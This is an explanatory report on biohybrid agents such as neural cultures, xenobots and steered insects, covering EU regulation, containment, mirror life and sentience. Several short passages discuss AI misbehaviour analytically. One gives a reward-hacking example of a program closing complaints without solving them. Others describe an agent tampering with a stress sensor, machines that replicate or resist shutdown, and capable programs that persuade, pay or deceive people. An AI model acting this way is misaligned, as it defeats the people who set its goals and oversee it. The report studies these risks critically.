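The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It must operate with some autonomy, and it may adapt after people start using it. A CL1's living neurons do not rule it out, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count biological systems as machine-based if they provide computing capacity. A CL1 that learned to choose moves in a game would therefore probably count as an AI system. But the Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, and most of its strict duties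 apply to particular uses, such as selecting job applicants. A xenobot has no computer, and nobody has shown that it infers anything, so it falls outside the definition even if the software that designed it is an AI system.

EU law on genetically modified organisms depends on changes to genes. The main directive covers living things, other than human beings, whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. A separate directive on laboratory work covers modified microorganisms, a category that includes animal cells in culture. A CL1 could come under the laboratory rules if its neurons carried added genes, assuming that human cells count as animal cells. An unmodified xenobot is outside both directives, however unusual its body, because it has the genes of an ordinary frog. A neurobot with an added gene for a fluorescent protein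 would be closer to the main directive's definition, but lawyers would still have to decide whether it can replicate or transfer genetic material, as the directive requires of an organism.

The EU's rules on human tissue mainly concern patient safety. They cover cells intended for use in or on a human body, so they do not cover neurons that stay in a computer. The person who donated the cells has to rely on other protections, such as national consent rules and data protection law. Anthrobots would come under stricter rules if doctors put them into patients.

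The directive on animal research protects live vertebrates, including larvae that can feed themselves, as well as octopuses and their relatives. It does not cover human neurons in a dish, because they are not animals. A xenobot comes from a vertebrate, but it never becomes a larva and lives only on its yolk, so it is not protected either, although the adult frogs that supply the eggs are.

| EU rules | CL1 with human neurons | Xenobot made from unmodified frog cells |
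|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably apply, except when its only purpose is research | Do not apply |
| Genetic modification | May apply if the neurons carry added genes | Do not apply |
| Human tissue | Do not apply while the cells stay in the machine | Do not apply |
| Animal research | Do not apply | Apply to the frogs that supply the eggs, but not to the xenobot |

None of these laws protects the living part of either device for its own sake. They also would not cover the release of an unmodified xenobot into a pond, since the rules on releasing organisms apply only to modified ones.

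Levin and Resnik want legal categories that fit beings that are neither clearly alive nor clearly machines. Lawmakers could base each rule on the property that makes it necessary. Rules on release could depend on whether something can survive and spread, whatever its genes, and rules on research could depend on evidence that it can suffer, whether or not it counts as an animal. A single category for all hybrids would be a poor solution because it would put a xenobot under the same rules as a person with a brain implant.

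## What makes partly living agents hard to contain and direct?

Existing biobots and neural cultures are easy to contain because they depend on people for almost everything. For example, EU rules on releasing organisms would not stop anyone from putting an unmodified xenobot in a pond, but it would probably die within two weeks because it cannot eat and its yolk runs out. Biobots and neural cultures are harder to direct than software because nobody can copy a living agent exactly, restore an earlier version of it or read its complete state.

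### What an escaped agent would need

An escaped agent can spread only if it finds food, withstands local conditions and leaves enough offspring. Suppose each one leaves *R* surviving offspring on average and then dies. If 1,000 escape, the number alive after ten generations is:

1,000 × *R*¹⁰

About one agent is left if *R* is 0.5, but there are about 2,600 if *R* is 1.1. Whether *R* is above or below 1 therefore matters far more than how many escape. To evolve by natural selection, the agents must also differ in ways their offspring inherit.

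*R* is almost certainly 0 for a xenobot in a pond, because the xenobot would find no loose frog stem cells to push into piles. Even in the laboratory, where researchers provided those cells, replication soon stopped. An invasive xenobot would have to eat, make new cells from its own and pass on improvements to its offspring. Anthrobots are even less suited to a pond. The temperature might suit xenobots, because frog embryos develop in ponds, but anthrobots' human cells need a nutrient liquid close to body temperature.

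A neural culture needs warmth, sterile conditions and regular supplies of nutrients and gases, and its cells would soon die outside a machine that provides them. Mature neurons do not divide, so a culture cannot replace dead cells or spread. The more ordinary biological hazard is a virus in the donated human tissue, which laboratories manage by screening donors and protecting staff. A culture could also do harm through the computer it controls, but the software limits what its signals can reach.

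Steered animals are the exception, because a cockroach can already feed, reproduce and evolve without help. When its battery dies, it becomes an ordinary cockroach again, and its young hatch without electronics. The ecological risk is therefore the same as when any species is introduced to a new place. A new population would need a fertile female or a pair, a suitable climate and enough food. Operators could largely avoid this risk by using a local species or only males.

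No biobot or neural culture is known to have harmed an ecosystem. Robots that join groups of animals could cause harm without surviving or reproducing, for example by leading wild fish away from a feeding ground. Experiments have shown that robots can influence an animal group's choices, but damage to a wild population is still conjecture.

### Safeguards for useful devices

The limits that make today's biobots safe also make them less useful outdoors, so engineers have a reason to remove those limits. *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* illustrates this with an imagined device that cleans microplastics from the ocean. It moves using invertebrate muscle, which it keeps alive with nutrients from the water. Its makers ensure that it stays near the release site and breaks down after a while. It still enters the food chain, and experts warn that species that eat it could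 die out and that microplastics could reach people's food.

Both imagined safeguards could work well and still leave a problem. If a company released a million cleaners and 99.9% broke down on schedule, 1,000 would remain. This might be acceptable if they could not reproduce, because their number could only fall. If they could reproduce with an *R* above 1, those 1,000 could start a permanent population.

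Harm can also grow with the number of devices, even when none of them reproduces, and a safety assessment of one prototype would not reveal this growth in harm. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company makes drones with muscle grown from the cells of a migratory bird, and every ten drones harm one bird of another species, so 10,000 drones would harm 1,000 birds. If the company halved the rate but made four times as many drones, the number of harmed birds would double.

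The paper recommends risk assessments for each use, ethics statements in published research and review boards that consider effects outside the laboratory. It also proposes mandatory ethical impact assessments, clear accountability for harm and an international framework. In the meantime, existing policies for synthetic biology could be a starting point. Researchers had given these questions little attention. A search in May 2023 found 1,648 publications on biohybrid devices. Only 11 mentioned ethics in the abstract, title or keywords, and only five of those were relevant.

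These are mostly procedures for making a decision, and they set no limit that a device must meet before release. Engineers could test the cleaner in sealed tanks of unsterilized seawater, measure how long its tissue survives and check what remains after it breaks down. They could also require that the device become inactive if its control system fails. An ethics statement would be more informative if it reported such results.

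The paper also warns of misuse, including in warfare, and compares the problem to overseeing drones and autonomous weapons. Steered insects are the clearest example, since they could carry sensors into places where people expect privacy. Neural cultures add little to what a hostile user could do with an ordinary computer, which is cheaper and more reliable. Overseeing operators and what their devices carry would therefore probably prevent more harm than rules about living tissue alone.

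### Mirror bacteria and the case for not building something

Scientists have concluded that no safeguard would be good enough for mirror bacteria. Nobody has made these bacteria, and they would not be hybrid agents because they would have no machine parts. But they show what kind of organism would lead its own would-be makers to call for a ban.

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that this could protect it from immune systems and natural enemies, because both recognize other organisms partly by the shapes of their molecules.

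Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to recognize an invader, and that they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria would not be able to infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might fail to consume them. The rest of the evidence is inference, since nobody has observed a mirror bacterium infecting an animal or spreading through soil.

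Many nutrients also come in the wrong form for mirror bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacteria might not starve. Common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no left or right form, they write, and enough of these exist in many natural environments and inside potential hosts. Poorer food would lower the number of offspring, and so *R*, while fewer enemies would raise it. Nobody can yet calculate which effect would be larger, and the answer would differ from place to place.

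Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. If one cell in 100 million lost this dependence through a mutation, a flask of ten billion cells would contain about 100 that could live without the chemical. With two independent safeguards of this kind, only about one cell in a million flasks would overcome both. But this calculation covers only mutations. A laboratory accident could release the bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues add that someone could deliberately remove the safeguards or use the same methods to build a version without them.

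They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. They also recommended preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They did not want new restrictions on ordinary research with mirror molecules, some of which may become long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria would bring few benefits that researchers could not get in other ways.

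The warning carries some weight because several of its 38 signatories had a stake in the opposite conclusion. Some had spent years working toward the technology, according to Think Global Health, and most of the group were skeptical of the danger at first. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work that aimed in part to "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

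The warning has since spread from scientific journals to policy reports. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and cited enzymes that can already copy mirror genetic material. Researchers still cannot make the most complicated parts of a mirror cell, and no group is known to be building one. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimated that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years.

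Governments usually tighten rules as evidence of harm accumulates. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that this approach would fail for mirror life because there may be few warning signs, and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. Voluntary commitments would be quicker to agree on than a treaty, but they would not bind anyone who dismisses the danger or mistakenly believes that mirror life would make a controllable weapon.

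This reasoning does not support a ban on current biobots, which cannot feed or multiply outdoors. It would begin to apply if engineers gave biobots both abilities, along with inherited variation and a way to avoid natural enemies. Researchers could agree in advance not to combine these traits and still work on each one separately where it has a medical use.

### Do the controls for software work on living tissue?

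Containment means keeping an agent away from things it could damage, and direction means getting it to do what people want. Software engineers have several tools for directing a program that depend on exact copies. They can save the program before training it, compare the new version with the old one, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. The table compares an ordinary AI program with the two main kinds of living construct.

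| | AI program | Neural culture | Biobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact copies in seconds | Nobody can copy its learned connections | Another one made the same way will differ |
| Pausing | Can stop and resume from the same state | Cells stay active and keep changing | Cells keep using their food supply |
| Resetting | Engineers can restore a saved version | No saved version exists | Usually means making a new one |
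| Inspecting | Every internal number is readable, though its meaning may be unclear | Electrodes record a small sample | Microscopes show movement and structure; measuring gene activity usually destroys the tissue |
| Retraining | Engineers can train and compare several versions | Feedback has produced modest, variable gains | No proven learning; engineers change its body or surroundings |
| Testing before use | Engineers can test the exact version people will use | The culture may change after the test | The test uses up part of a short life |

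A chip with 60 electrodes and 200,000 neurons has about one electrode for every 3,300 neurons. Better electrodes would help, but a recording of activity would still not show the strength of every connection. AI researchers, by contrast, can read every connection in a program and still not know what many of them do together.

Differences between individuals also limit what developers can learn from a test. If an AI program passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. They can then distribute the version they tested. If a living culture passes 300 trials, they learn much less about how a culture in another dish will behave. Zhou and colleagues used 26 cultures in their grid experiments. If all 26 had passed a safety test, up to about 11% of similar cultures might still fail it, at the same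 confidence level.

*Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* points out that engineers can use physical laws to predict how electric charges interact, but have no equivalent laws for biohybrid robots. Two robots made by the same process may not even be nominally identical. Engineers therefore have to test each robot, monitor it during use and keep its tasks simple enough that small differences do not matter.

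Living tissue is harder to test and correct than an AI program, but it is easier to keep in one place because it is hard to copy. Someone who steals a program can run thousands of copies, and deleting the original will not remove them. A thief who takes a trained culture has only one fragile dish and must keep it alive.

Hybrids also differ in what they do when their controls fail. The MIT muscle robot stops swimming when nobody flashes a light at it, and a robot controlled by a culture can stop when the computer loses the signal, but a steered cockroach walks away. On a rescue mission this may only mean losing an insect, but the same failure would be much more serious in a large animal or a device carrying something dangerous.

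### Parts with goals of their own

The cockroach walks away because its living part has goals that the operator did not choose, such as reaching a dark corner. A motor may break, but it has no goals of its own. The operator has to work with the cockroach's goals or overpower them.

Like insects, cells maintain themselves, though they are less independent. Muscle changes with use, and neurons form and lose connections between sessions, so a hybrid could behave differently after a month even if its software stayed the same. Engineers can switch off learning in software that keeps learning during use, but they cannot take away a neuron's capacity to change and expect it to stay healthy.

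#### Cancer as a loss of connection

Levin thinks cancer shows what happens when living parts stop serving the goals of the whole. Tiny channels called gap junctions connect many neighboring cells and let molecules pass directly from inside one cell to inside the next. Doctor and colleagues, including Levin, write that when an injured cell releases a burst of calcium, the next cell responds as if it had been injured itself, because the calcium carries no label to show where it came from. Cells that share signals this way cannot easily hide anything from one another, and a cell that harms its neighbor will soon feel the effects.

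On this account, connected cells remain just as selfish, but the "self" they protect becomes larger, and they can pursue goals such as building an organ, which no single cell could represent. When a cell loses its connections, it returns to the older goals of single-celled life. It multiplies and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Levin writes in his Noema essay that the selves of cancer cells "just become smaller", and he hopes doctors will be able to reconnect such cells instead of killing them.

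This is only part of the biology of cancer. Tumor cells also accumulate mutations, and the cells that multiply fastest or resist treatment come to dominate. Restoring a cell's connections may not help if mutations prevent it from responding normally. Reconnection is experimental, and success in patients would support Levin's account much better than its intuitive appeal does.

Cancer is a fitting analogy for misaligned AI in systems whose parts could work independently. For example, many robots in a warehouse might share information about a delivery. If one loses contact with the others, it may keep clearing its own route by pushing boxes into their way. Its goal has narrowed, and restoring the connection could solve the problem.

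The analogy fits a single AI program less well. Levin says that current AI consists of reliable parts with little agency, so those parts have no earlier life to return to. A program can also be misaligned even when all its parts work together perfectly, because it was given the wrong target. For example, if a company rewards a program for the number of customer complaints it closes, the program may close them without solving anything.

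Closer connection can also be dangerous, because if a cell cannot distinguish its own signals from its neighbor's, a false signal can spread as easily as a true one. Similarly, robots that used one another's data without checking it would cooperate smoothly only until one sent bad data. Gap junctions pass signals between cells without recording where they came from, but engineers would want robots to keep track of the source of the information they share.

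The analogy at least suggests an experiment for hybrids. Engineers could weaken the connection between the living and machine parts in steps to see when the hybrid stopped pursuing its assigned task, then restore the connection and check whether it resumed. If the hybrid did not resume the task, the tissue had probably changed, and reconnecting the parts would be a poor emergency measure.

### Could engineers build agents that care?

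Doctor and colleagues propose that care, or concern for relieving stress, drives intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to identify and seek that relief. An agent that responds to the stress of others has to notice and influence more of the world, so they expect its intelligence to grow with its care. They suggest making only beings with a large capacity for compassion towards others.

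Their model is the Bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to seek complete knowledge to help all beings. They draw the range of the Bodhisattva's concern as infinite from the moment of the vow, but admit that a person who has just taken it will mostly go on living as before. An AI program's written promise to help everyone would be no more reliable than a newly taken vow.

A wide range of concern does not make an agent kind. Suppose an agent acts to reduce this total:

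its own stress + *w* × the stress of others

If *w* is 1, an agent treats other beings' stress as equal to its own. If *w* is 0, it ignores their stress. If *w* is −1, it tries to make them worse off. An agent with a *w* of −1 has to attend to others as closely as one with a *w* of 1, so the range of its concern can be just as large.

Doctor and colleagues consider a similar case in Māra, a Buddhist figure who wants to prevent every being from awakening. They argue that Māra only wants to maintain the present state, which takes less knowledge and action than helping everyone change. This seems doubtful, because a jailer who wants to prevent every escape has to keep up with each new plan the prisoners make. Measuring the size of an agent's concern therefore cannot replace checking what the agent aims to do.

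Even an agent with a positive *w* could reduce stress in the wrong way. It might sedate an anxious person, persuade them to want less or interfere with the sensor that measures their stress. All three would narrow the measured gap between the person's current and optimal states. The designers would still have to decide whose view of the optimal state to use, which is a large part of the original problem.

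Doctor and colleagues illustrate care with a chess player, who cares about reaching certain board positions, but they do not offer a test of care for others. Researchers could test this by pairing an agent with a partner that has a different goal and letting the agent help when doing so would leave it worse off. They would stop rewarding the agent for helping and change the partner's goal without telling the agent. If the agent noticed the change and helped with the new goal, that would be better evidence of care than any concern it stated. The test would still show only how the agent behaved under those conditions, not whether it felt anything for its partner.

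Later work has taken up the idea that alignment could grow out of relationships. Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, wants AI agents to treat themselves as parts of a larger whole, as cells in a body do, and calls this aim "organic alignment." In a speculative master's thesis, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Giuffrida (2026) argues that autonomous agents inherently resist control, so people should coordinate with AI through shared incentives.

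Engineers could test how much an agent's cooperation depends on shared incentives by listing what it needs from people, removing those needs one at a time in a simulation and seeing whether it still cooperated. A cell usually cannot survive outside its body, but a machine that could power and repair itself might no longer need people. Its cooperation could then end if it depended only on shared incentives.

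### Could a simple machine become an invasive species?

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines of this independent kind could be dangerous well before any AI became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. He says that intelligence alone gives a machine no reason to act, while even a bacterium acts to survive. It captures energy, maintains its body and reproduces. Evolution produced such agents long before it produced brains, and bacteria kill many people without planning to.

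He cites a robot from 1998 whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that if a machine like that could also make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels. He recommends engineering standards that restrict machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to detect unexpected activity in computer networks. If an audit found such activity, officials could respond with methods adapted from epidemic control.

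Zebra mussels and bacteria show that an agent can cause great harm with little or no intelligence. The idea that a machine could acquire the same abilities is a conjecture. The 1998 robot could not make any of its own parts. A bacterium builds itself from small molecules around it, but a robot needs chips, motors and batteries from factories all over the world. Until machines can make or obtain all of these without people, a population of escaped robots will have an *R* of 0, like xenobots in a pond, and will shrink as its members break down.

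This objection does not apply to software, which needs no factory to reproduce. Computer worms already copy themselves onto other people's machines and run on electricity their owners pay for. Hossaini notes that computer viruses are not known to mutate spontaneously but could become dangerously unpredictable if they did. This is the most plausible version of his argument, but it departs from his claim that the danger lies in machines that harvest their own energy, since a worm can spread without harvesting any.

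His proposed standard would therefore miss some dangerous programs while restricting harmless devices, such as a weather station with a solar panel. An energy audit could also miss a program that used a little power on each of a million computers, because each computer's ordinary use varies by much more than that from hour to hour. Regulators would do better to look for unauthorized copying, changes that pass from one copy to the next, and the ability to keep running after people try to shut the system down.

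Intelligence still matters, even though simple agents can be dangerous. A very capable program might not need to build its own power station if it could get people to run one by persuading, paying or deceiving them. A program can also cause serious harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, even if Hossaini is right that current systems pursue only such goals. Chatbots, for example, can harm users without reproducing or seeking energy.

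Hossaini's invasive machine would need to capture energy and reproduce, and the cells in a hybrid can already capture energy, while some can also divide. But to spread as a hybrid, an agent would have to reproduce both its tissue and its machinery, and nobody has built one that can. The cells on the MIT swimmer cannot grow it a new gel body, and the ocean cleaner would need a factory for its compartments even if its muscle could grow.

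## Could hybrid agents suffer, and what would they be owed?

Underfeeding a neural culture or overriding a cockroach's choice of direction may wrong the hybrid if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A long tradition in philosophy holds that sentience is enough for moral status, which means that a being's interests count for its own sake. No experiment has shown that a biobot or a neural culture is sentient. Apart from people with implants, the existing hybrids most likely to be sentient are the animals that engineers steer, because they may have been able to feel pain before anyone attached a machine.

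### Why a capable system need not feel anything

Intelligence concerns what a system can do, agency concerns whether it acts toward goals, and sentience concerns what, if anything, it feels. Medical cases show that behavior doesn't always match feeling. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person's foot may still pull away from a pinprick that the person cannot feel. Someone who saw only the leg would assume that the pin hurt. If anesthesia fails in a patient who has also received a muscle-paralyzing drug, the patient may feel the surgery but be unable to move.

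Intelligence is no better a guide to whether an agent can suffer. A chess program's ability to beat every human player gives us no reason to think that it can suffer, and newborns can feel pain before they can play any game. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suggests that people confuse intelligence with consciousness partly because they have both and consider themselves special. He accepts that the two may be connected in some cases. Regret, for example, plausibly requires the ability to reason about different courses of action.

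### Organization, life and precaution

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system is organized, whatever it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the right organization is a computation, so a program that performed it would be conscious on any computer. In a well-known argument for this view, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking and acting as before, and it seems odd that their experience could fade without their noticing.

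This argument assumes that a chip could do everything important that a neuron does, which Seth doubts. Some biological functions involve a particular material by definition. A computer can simulate digestion in detail, but it will not digest any food. Seth thinks consciousness may be similar. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He does not think life has to be based on carbon.

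Seth starts from the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions that turn out wrong. Some of these signals come from inside the body, where an animal has to keep conditions within narrow limits to survive. Seth thinks that conscious experience brings together signals from the body and the outside world to help keep those conditions stable. He traces the same kind of regulation down to the metabolism of single cells. If he is right, there may be no level at which an engineer could separate the program from the living material that runs it.

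In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. For example, a robot that had to manage its own temperature and battery would also regulate a body. Seth grants this, but notes that such a robot would not continually produce itself as an organism does. He still has to explain why that difference matters for feeling, and he admits that his whole case may be wrong.

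The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a way to act without choosing between these theories. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system that falls short can still be a priority for investigation if more research could plausibly change that. Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate after hearing from experts.

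| | Language model | Neural culture | Biobot without neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Possible if it has the right organization, which its abilities alone do not prove | Possible in principle, but a small network with a simple task may lack that organization | Unlikely, since no known part of it is organized like a mind |
| Biological naturalism | Ruled out on ordinary computers | Alive, but does not regulate a body | Alive, but life alone is not enough |
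| Birch's approach | Investigate, and give little weight to what it says about its feelings | Investigate, and watch for structures linked to sentience | Low priority unless new evidence appears |

If feeling requires life, as biological naturalism holds, a neural culture is more likely to feel something than a language model, although their abilities might suggest the opposite. A language model can hold a conversation and write software, whereas the best neural cultures have barely learned when to move forward on a small grid.

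How much this should affect our judgment depends on how confident we are in the theory. To use invented numbers, suppose a language model has a 10% chance of being sentient if functionalism is true and no chance if biological naturalism is true. Suppose a neural culture has a 0.1% chance under functionalism and a 1% chance under biological naturalism. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely would then give the language model a 5% chance of being sentient and the culture about 0.6%. They would consider the culture more likely to be sentient only if they were more than about 91% confident in biological naturalism.

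Seth considers organoids an interesting test case because they are alive but typically lack a body and surroundings. A neural culture in a CL1 is similar because pumps and heaters do the regulating that his theory connects with feeling. The culture would be a stronger candidate for feeling if it had to keep itself fed through its own activity. That would also give it more agency in Solé and colleagues' sense, so engineers who make hybrids do more to keep themselves alive may also make them more likely to suffer.

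Biobots without neurons are serious candidates for feeling only under a much broader theory of what can feel. Seth discusses a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that even bacteria have a physical basis for feeling in the voltage their metabolism maintains across their membranes. If Lane is right, a xenobot's cells might feel something, but so might the bacteria in yogurt. Making a xenobot would raise a new moral problem only if the whole xenobot felt something that its separate cells did not.

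### DishBrain and the meaning of "sentience"

The dispute over DishBrain, the neural culture that played Pong, was partly about the meaning of "sentience". Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used the word in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* to mean responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which does not require any experience. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

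Thirty researchers responded in the same journal. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) discussed why many scientists had reacted negatively to the work, despite enthusiastic press coverage. Kagan's team replied that it had taken care not to oversell its results, and again invited other researchers to help agree on definitions.

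The claim was fairly modest under the team's definition of sentience. A phone that learns how bright its owner likes the screen in different lighting would also meet that definition, and nobody worries about the phone's welfare. But most readers associate sentience with feeling, and many see only a paper's title. Seth avoids the word because people use it in such different ways. A less ambiguous title would have said that the neurons adapted to feedback, the claim the experiment could test.

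### What could count as evidence?

Researchers often look for pain in an animal's behavior, such as guarding a wound, giving up food to avoid a shock or choosing water that contains a painkiller. A neural culture has no limbs to guard, and it can make only the choices its software allows. If its activity shifts away from patterns that lead to random pulses, the pulses aren't necessarily unpleasant, since they may only disrupt its connections.

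Language models have the opposite problem, because they produce familiar signs of feeling too easily. They learned from text in which people describe pain, so they can describe it convincingly whether or not they feel it. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and it could become worse in hybrids. Levin predicts in his Noema essay that language interfaces will let people communicate with organs that "never had a voice before". If such an interface to a liver produced the words "I am in pain", the words would come from the language model. Engineers could replace the liver's signals with a recording from another liver and see whether the words changed. A change would show that the model was tracking the liver's condition, but not that the liver felt pain.

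Anatomy is harder to fake than words, but neuron counts can mislead as evidence of sentience. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) grew out of an international meeting of scientists, ethicists and patient advocates in November 2025. It reports that organoids can now contain one to two million neurons, roughly as many as a bee's brain, and that scientists increasingly recognize honeybees as potentially sentient. But most of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, and people can lose much of it and remain conscious. A bee's neurons also receive signals from its eyes and antennae and control a body that has to find food.

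Current organoids have no senses or muscles and do not regulate an internal environment. Researchers think consciousness in mammals requires connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and current organoids lack these too. These are good reasons to think organoids are unlikely to be sentient, but they do not rule it out, because bees may be sentient and also lack a mammalian cortex.

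Participants at the Asilomar Conference suggested looking for sustained rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. They also proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethical review. Birch proposes a more specific trigger, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. In a hybrid, researchers would also have to check which part produces each sign. They can learn little about the tissue from a rhythm that stops whenever the computer stops sending pulses.

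### Mice with a mostly human cortex

Researchers can give human neurons senses and a moving body by putting them into an animal. In September 2026, a team at Stanford University described "xenocortical" mice, in which human cells form most of the cortex. These mice contain no machine, so they are not hybrid agents, but they show what human neural tissue can do in a body.

The researchers bred mice that lacked about 98% of their cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory. A few days after each mouse was born, they placed small pieces of human cortical tissue in the empty space. The tissue grew and connected with the rest of the brain. After three months, it made up about 92% of the cortex by volume in the seven mice the team measured, as Farahany and Seth report in *Xenocortical mice* (2026).

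*Scientists Unleash Franken-Mice With Brains That Are Nearly Half Human* (Landymore, 2026) reports that nearly half of each mouse's brain was human by volume. Its title uses the kind of Frankenstein imagery that participants at Asilomar had complained about. The human share of neurons was much smaller. NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports that the researchers removed about 14 million mouse neurons and added about 4 million human ones. An ordinary mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so only about one in 15 neurons in the altered brain would be human.

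The human tissue appeared to restore some abilities. Mice with the grafts remembered which parts of a Y-shaped maze they had just explored, while mice missing their cortex did no better than chance. But the grafted mice also spent less time at the center of a dark chamber than ordinary mice did, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of anxiety. The missing mouse cortex cannot explain this, because mice without a cortex spent more time at the center than the grafted mice. If the grafted mice consciously feel anxious, the transplant may have made their lives worse.

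#### Were the mice conscious?

Farahany and Seth think these mice may have no experiences at all. Waves of activity crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second, which is more like activity in the cortex of a human fetus midway through pregnancy than in that of an awake mouse. On some theories, however, the brainstem and other deep structures are enough for basic experience. The mice kept those structures, so they might feel something even if the human tissue contributes nothing.

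The team ended its experiments when the human cells were about six months old. According to NPR, the team meant to stop before the cells could form a connection that some researchers consider a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany, who served on the project's unpaid ethics board, supported the decision. But Farahany and Seth report that substantial connections between the thalamus and the graft had already formed, although the mice lacked other cells that the wider network needs. The stopping point was a reasonable precaution, but it did not clearly separate mice that could be conscious from mice that could not.

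Farahany and Seth recommend giving the mice several tests, because no single test is reliable across species. In one, a mouse repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different fifth tone, and may come to expect the change. Five identical tones then break the overall pattern, even though each tone matches the one before it. If the grafted mice responded to this and other tests much as ordinary mice do, that would be evidence of at least mouse-like consciousness.

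This approach depends on having ordinary mice for comparison. Researchers can likewise compare a steered cockroach with an unmodified one, but a neural culture has no ordinary counterpart that people already accept as sentient. If a culture passed a test designed for mice, that would be much weaker evidence of sentience, especially if the software connected to the culture could pass the test alone.

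### What current guidance covers

The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research treat most transplants of human cells into animals after birth as of little concern. When the cells go into the brain, the guidelines call for pilot studies, data on the animals' normal behavior and continued monitoring of their welfare. A 2025 update left these provisions unchanged. Farahany and Seth point out that the guidelines do not specify which findings should make researchers pause.

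Louisiana and Arizona make it a crime to create a nonhuman life form whose brain comes mainly from human neural tissue, but both exempt transplants after birth. The Stanford team did its transplants after birth and still produced an almost entirely human cortex. The timing of a transplant therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much of the brain will be human.

In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends that regulators, funders, tissue banks and journal editors agree on a definition of sentience for organoids and list features that might indicate it. It also recommends that the government update its 2016 guidance on human material in animals, and that universities and companies record all their organoid projects. Including companies matters for hybrids because private firms such as Cortical Labs and FinalSpark supply many of the neural cultures that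 researchers use. The British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026) reports that early discussions of national guidance had begun by July.

Researchers at Asilomar agreed that organoids are still too simple to require immediate action, according to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*. The conference report proposes continuous international monitoring but does not settle who would run it. It also raises the question of what moral status a combined organoid and machine would have, which it considers largely theoretical for now. A more immediate question is whether using donated cells in computers should require separate permission from the donors, since some may support medical research but object to this use.

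Farahany and Seth want independent review to be mandatory when researchers use older human tissue or a new host species, or find that an animal has gained unusual abilities or is worse off. They also want a standard record before, during and after each study, based on the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. Such a record would also suit neural cultures, and could list the age and number of the neurons, the stimulation they receive and the findings that would end the experiment. It would need regular updates, because the tissue keeps changing after the first inspection.

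### Levin's two errors

In his Noema essay, Levin describes two mistakes people can make with unfamiliar beings. One is "objectophelia", or becoming attached to an object that seems to have a mind but cannot return the relationship. The other, which he considers worse, is to "only love your own kind". He blames this second mistake for many of the moral failures of the past.

The ability to return affection is a sensible test for a friend but a poor test of moral status, since a fish may feel pain even if it never returns its owner's affection. A person could therefore avoid both misplaced affection and neglect by protecting a hybrid from harm without treating it as a friend. *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* mentions companion robots that are half biological. The owner of such a robot could make both errors at once, by loving its voice, which comes from ordinary software,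 and never thinking about the living neurons that control its balance.

History gives Levin's ranking some support. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anesthesia, partly because doctors feared the risks of the drugs and partly because many believed that babies did not feel pain as adults do. The mistake about pain caused terrible suffering. Because those babies had human nervous systems and cried when hurt, the example shows that people can ignore strong evidence of suffering, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar machines are likely to suffer.

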